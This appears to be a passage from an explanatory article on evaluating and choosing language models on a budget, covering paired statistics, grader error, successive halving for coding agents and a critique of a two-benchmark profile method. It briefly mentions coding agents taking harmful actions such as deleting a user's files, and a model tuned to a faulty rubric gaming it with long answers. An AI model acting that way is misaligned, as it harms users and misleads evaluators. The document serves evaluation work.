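The covariance is larger when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that V, the variance of the per-item score difference, is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. That is half its unpaired value, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 600 items if both models answer the same ones, instead of 1,200 separate items for each model.

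Asking each question several times and averaging the results often reduces noise more than pairing the two models' results by question. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Regrading is also a paired comparison, since each answer has two grades. Suppose that, of all the answers, 18% pass with B's grader but fail with the experts, and 2% do the reverse. The grader's pass rate is then 16 points higher than the experts', with a standard error on 200 answers of √((0.20 − 0.16²)/200), or 3.0 points. The company can also pair each item with a reworded version. It can't pair public items with fresh ones, because they are different questions, so measuring overfitting takes larger samples.

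All these calculations assume independent items. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error would be 7 to 11 points instead of 4.3, and even a 16-point loss could be in doubt.

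### Spending a fixed budget

Measuring every term precisely would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. A company with a fixed budget could proceed like this:

1. Write down the candidate models, the types of input, and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Run a small probe for each failure mode, such as 100 fresh items and 100 recorded requests, with experts regrading 50 of the answers. If the product has several turns or takes actions, also compare whole requests with the same requests given in parts.
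3. Estimate a plausible range for each model's value in use. Put the current favourite at the bottom of its range and every rival at the top. If the favourite still leads, stop testing.
4. Otherwise, buy the evidence most likely to change the choice for its price, giving more weight to errors that would cost more.
5. Drop the models that can no longer win, and return to step 3 until the choice is settled or the money runs out.
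6. Test the chosen model once on items that nobody has used before.

Probes of this size can detect only losses of roughly 12 points or more, but these large losses matter most for deciding where to direct resources next.

Step 3 is a simple case of Khosravi and Huo's test, which also works when several kinds of work share one budget. Suppose further testing places each model's value within 3 points of the figure in the first table. C is then worth at least 63. The company can drop B, which is worth at most 63, but it still has to compare A with C because A could be worth as much as 67.

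The range has to include possible grader error, which more testing with the same grader can't reduce. Khosravi and Huo measured grader error in a real log of video recommendations, as the mismatch between clicks and likes. When they allowed for that error, they could settle only 1 of 210 simulated decisions. They report an even larger error for judges on LMArena. If the uncertainty comes from the grader, the next money should be spent on experts rather than on more testing with the same grader.

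Step 4 can also show that further testing isn't worth the money. Suppose experts have graded 200 answers each from A and C to the same requests, and C leads by 2 points with a standard error of 3.4. If the company knows nothing else, choosing C now loses about 0.6 points on average compared with knowing for certain which model is better. With 100,000 requests a year and a cost of $0.50 per failure, one point is worth $500 a year, so certainty would be worth about $300 a year. If experts charge $5 per answer, $300 would buy only 60 graded answers, and the company should choose C without more testing. With ten million requests a year, certainty would be worth about $30,000 a year, and more grading could easily be worth more than it costs.

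### A document classifier

For example, an insurer that wants a model to sort incoming letters into complaints, claims and other correspondence does not need interaction tests, because each letter is a single request. If the insurer tests the model on its own recent letters, it can also skip the comparison of public and fresh items. Those letters are already both fresh and typical of use, so the insurer would only learn from the comparison why the public score was wrong.

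Two clerks should label the same sample independently to check that the categories are clear. If they agree, the grader is probably sound, and most of the budget can go to testing different types of letter. Splitting 200 letters equally among four types leaves 50 of each, which gives the difference between two types a standard error of almost 9 points. A reliable comparison takes several hundred letters of each type.

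A random sample may contain too few letters from rare categories. If 2% of letters are complaints, a sample of 1,200 contains only about 24. The insurer can add more complaints and then reweight the results to match the real proportions. It should also weight errors by cost, since overlooking a complaint may be far more expensive than misfiling an advertisement.

### A medical chat assistant

For an assistant that talks to patients, the greatest risks are interaction failures and a grader that misses what matters. Exam scores and simulated patients both predicted human results poorly in Bean and colleagues' study, so neither should be the deciding factor. The company should spend most of its budget on tests in which people describe symptoms in their own words, with a comparison group that has no assistant. Doctors can then judge the conversations and what people decided to do.

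The average score matters less here than rare and dangerous errors. If the assistant handles 300 emergencies without missing one, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an assistant with that rate has about a 5% chance of missing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the 300 conversations are independent. Ten each from 30 people would be weaker evidence, since one person tends to describe things the same way each time.

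If a 1% risk is too high, the company may do better to repair this one failure than to pay for thousands of conversations. For example, it could add a fixed rule that sends anyone who mentions certain symptoms to emergency care. It would then have to test whether people mention those symptoms without being asked.

### A coding agent

Coding agents are expensive to test because one attempt can involve many calls to a model. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) studied how a team should choose an agent, using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs. Their main data were 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved 14.6 percentage points fewer of the tasks, but 48 tasks were too few to establish that the more expensive agent was better.

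The limit comes from the number of tasks on which two agents differ. If they differ on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the probability of this result by chance is 2 · (1/2)^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 6. Six tasks out of 48 are 12.5 points, so no smaller gap can be significant. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a real gap has to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detection. A non-significant gap doesn't mean the agents are equally good, and a team would notice a real difference of 14.6 points.

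The team can save money by dropping weak agents early. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats choosing which model to test next as a series of decisions, each based on the results so far. Srinivasan and Menzies tested a simple version called successive halving, which spends the same amount on every remaining agent, drops the worse half and repeats.

Running all 34 agents on every task cost $5,400. Successive halving met the researchers' target for about $354, or 6.6% of that. The target was to pick, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that the full data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. Small benchmarks make this easier because they distinguish fewer agents. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the actual top scorer in only 60.5% of cases, although its choices were only 1.4 points worse on average. These simulations assumed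 that the tester knew each task's cost in advance. When the tester didn't, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, down from six and a tie on the seventh.

Estimating the cost of a benchmark requires a separate random sample of its tasks. Tasks of medium difficulty best distinguish agents, but a test limited to them underestimated the cost of the whole benchmark by 20.4%. The hardest tasks cost 1.69 times as much per attempt. Published costs can also be wrong. One was 11.7 times the reconstructed figure, apparently because the records included some stored text twice.

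After narrowing the choice to two or three agents, the team should test them on bugs it has recently fixed in its own code. The maintainers can review a sample of the patches that pass to estimate how often the grader accepts patches they would reject. The team should reveal the requirements gradually in some sessions, and in every session it should record harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, which a test of the final code may not detect.

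### When one failure hides another

When a model is tuned to a faulty rubric, both the measurement and the model need fixing, but the first table would show only the measurement problem. If the rubric gives long answers higher scores and a developer tunes B until its answers are long, B's score rises on public and fresh items alike, because both are graded with that rubric. The overfitting term stays at 2, and the whole loss appears under the grader. A better rubric would correct the measurement, but B would keep writing long answers until the developer changed the model or its prompt.

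Errors can also cancel, so correcting only one of them can make a decision worse. In Khosravi and Huo's video log, the automated system had sent different kinds of requests to different options. Choosing by the recorded clicks lost 1.76 units of value, and fully removing the bias from this uneven assignment raised the loss to 2.01. They explain that the assignment bias had partly offset the difference between clicks and likes. The increase is less than two standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to check the final outcome after every repair.

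Private tests become less reliable if a company keeps using them to make decisions, because the winner's curse applies to them too. If it compares 20 equally good versions of a prompt on 200 private items, the highest score will be nearly 6 points too high on average, assuming the chance errors are independent. The overestimate will be somewhat smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same items. The company should therefore reserve some items for the final test, record how often it has used the others, and replace them regularly.

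The mixture should be reported in points instead of percentages. An invented model D has scores of 80, 76, 84 and 70. It loses 4 points to overfitting, gains 8 on the company's easier inputs and loses 14 to the grader, for a total loss of 10. As percentages of the total, the terms are 40%, −80% and 140%, which are correct but hard to interpret.

### The case for a single score

A company that can deploy only one model eventually needs a single number to choose by. If experts can grade every candidate's answers to real requests, the company can compare the candidates' average grades without knowing the mixture of failure modes. Choosing a single score in advance also stops people from picking whichever measure favours the model they already like.

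This argument is good when the company makes the choice once and can afford expert grading. Knowing the mixture of failure modes becomes useful when the company wants to repair a model, relies mostly on a cheaper grader, or expects its inputs to change. The company can't tell from the experts' grades of 64 and 66 that A would far outperform C on benchmark-like requests. A score that combines several measurements, such as the PV score, may also weight them in a way that doesn't match what the company values.

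A related result comes from automated model design. With *ConflictGuide*, Xu and colleagues compared coding agents that saw only one task score with agents that also saw measurements of two competing behaviours. In one exploratory experiment, showing the extra measurements from the start narrowed the search too early. When agents saw them only after progress had slowed, 13.1% of their proposed changes improved both behaviours, compared with 7.2% for agents that saw only the task score. Designing a model is different from choosing one, but a buyer could similarly use one score to discard weak candidates, then measure the mixture of failure modes only in the finalists.

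### Reading a profile from two public scores

All these probes cost money, so it would be convenient to learn a model's strengths from scores that are already public. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, proposes a way to do this with SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Amin collected both scores for 34 models from ten companies and fitted a line:

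GPQA = 0.513 · SWE + 46.4

A model's profile is h, its GPQA score minus the score the line predicts from its SWE-bench result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench and 91.3 on GPQA, so its h is about +3.4. Amin calls a model reasoning-rich if h is above 5 and coding-rich if h is below −5, and recommends further checks if h is above 10 or below −10. An optional third score, for following instructions, provides another check, but Amin tested it on only four models.

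The profile can't identify any of the four failure modes because it has no results from fresh items, deployment inputs or a second grader. If contamination raised a model's SWE-bench score, h would fall and the model would look coding-rich. Amin acknowledges that h is descriptive, not causal, but uses its pattern over several releases to suggest whether a developer should retrain a model or wait.

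The labels are also too fine for the data. Models typically lie 8.2 points from the line, which is more than the 5 points needed to receive a label. Amin reports that five later models fell within the 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points on either side, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide. For Claude Opus 4.7, it runs from about 75 to 107 on a benchmark with a maximum of 100.

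One of the main findings seems to rest on a data error. Amin reports that DeepSeek moved from reasoning towards coding over four releases, as h fell from +11.2 for DeepSeek-V2.5 to −4.7 for V3.2. For the first two releases, Amin uses GPQA scores of 66.2 (V2.5) and 75.9 (V3), but DeepSeek's own table lists these as scores on MMLU-Pro, a different exam, and gives GPQA scores of 41.3 and 59.1. DeepSeek also gives V2.5 a SWE-bench score of 22.6, where Amin has 16.8. With DeepSeek's figures and Amin's line, h is −16.7 for V2.5 and −8.8 for V3. Both releases then look coding-rich instead of reasoning-rich, and the reported reversal disappears.

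Even with correct data, the profile depends on how a model is run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results for several model sizes and reasoning modes in one series. One combination of size and mode scored 73.6 on SWE-bench and 72.9 on GPQA, which gives an h of −11.3, large enough to warrant further checks. The strongest combination scored 80.6 and 90.1, for an h of +2.4. Amin found a similar shift of 7.8 points when GPT-5.4 used more computing power to answer, and treats it as a property of the method that users can exploit. A buyer who compares two models run in different modes could easily mistake the effect of the mode for a difference in the models' strengths.

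Among the leading models, calculating h adds almost no information beyond the GPQA score. The SWE-bench scores in *DeepSeek-V4*'s comparison of such models range only from 80.2 to 80.8, so the line predicts a GPQA score of about 88 for all of them, and each model's h is just its GPQA score minus 88.

Amin's comparison of score spreads is more useful. The top five models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on GPQA, which suggests that the coding benchmark no longer separates the leaders. A few well-chosen tests can also stand in for many others. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), a selection containing 1% of the questions in MMLU accounted for about 84% of the variation in models' scores across the suite. A buyer could therefore skip redundant public tests and spend more on testing with the company's own inputs and on expert grading.
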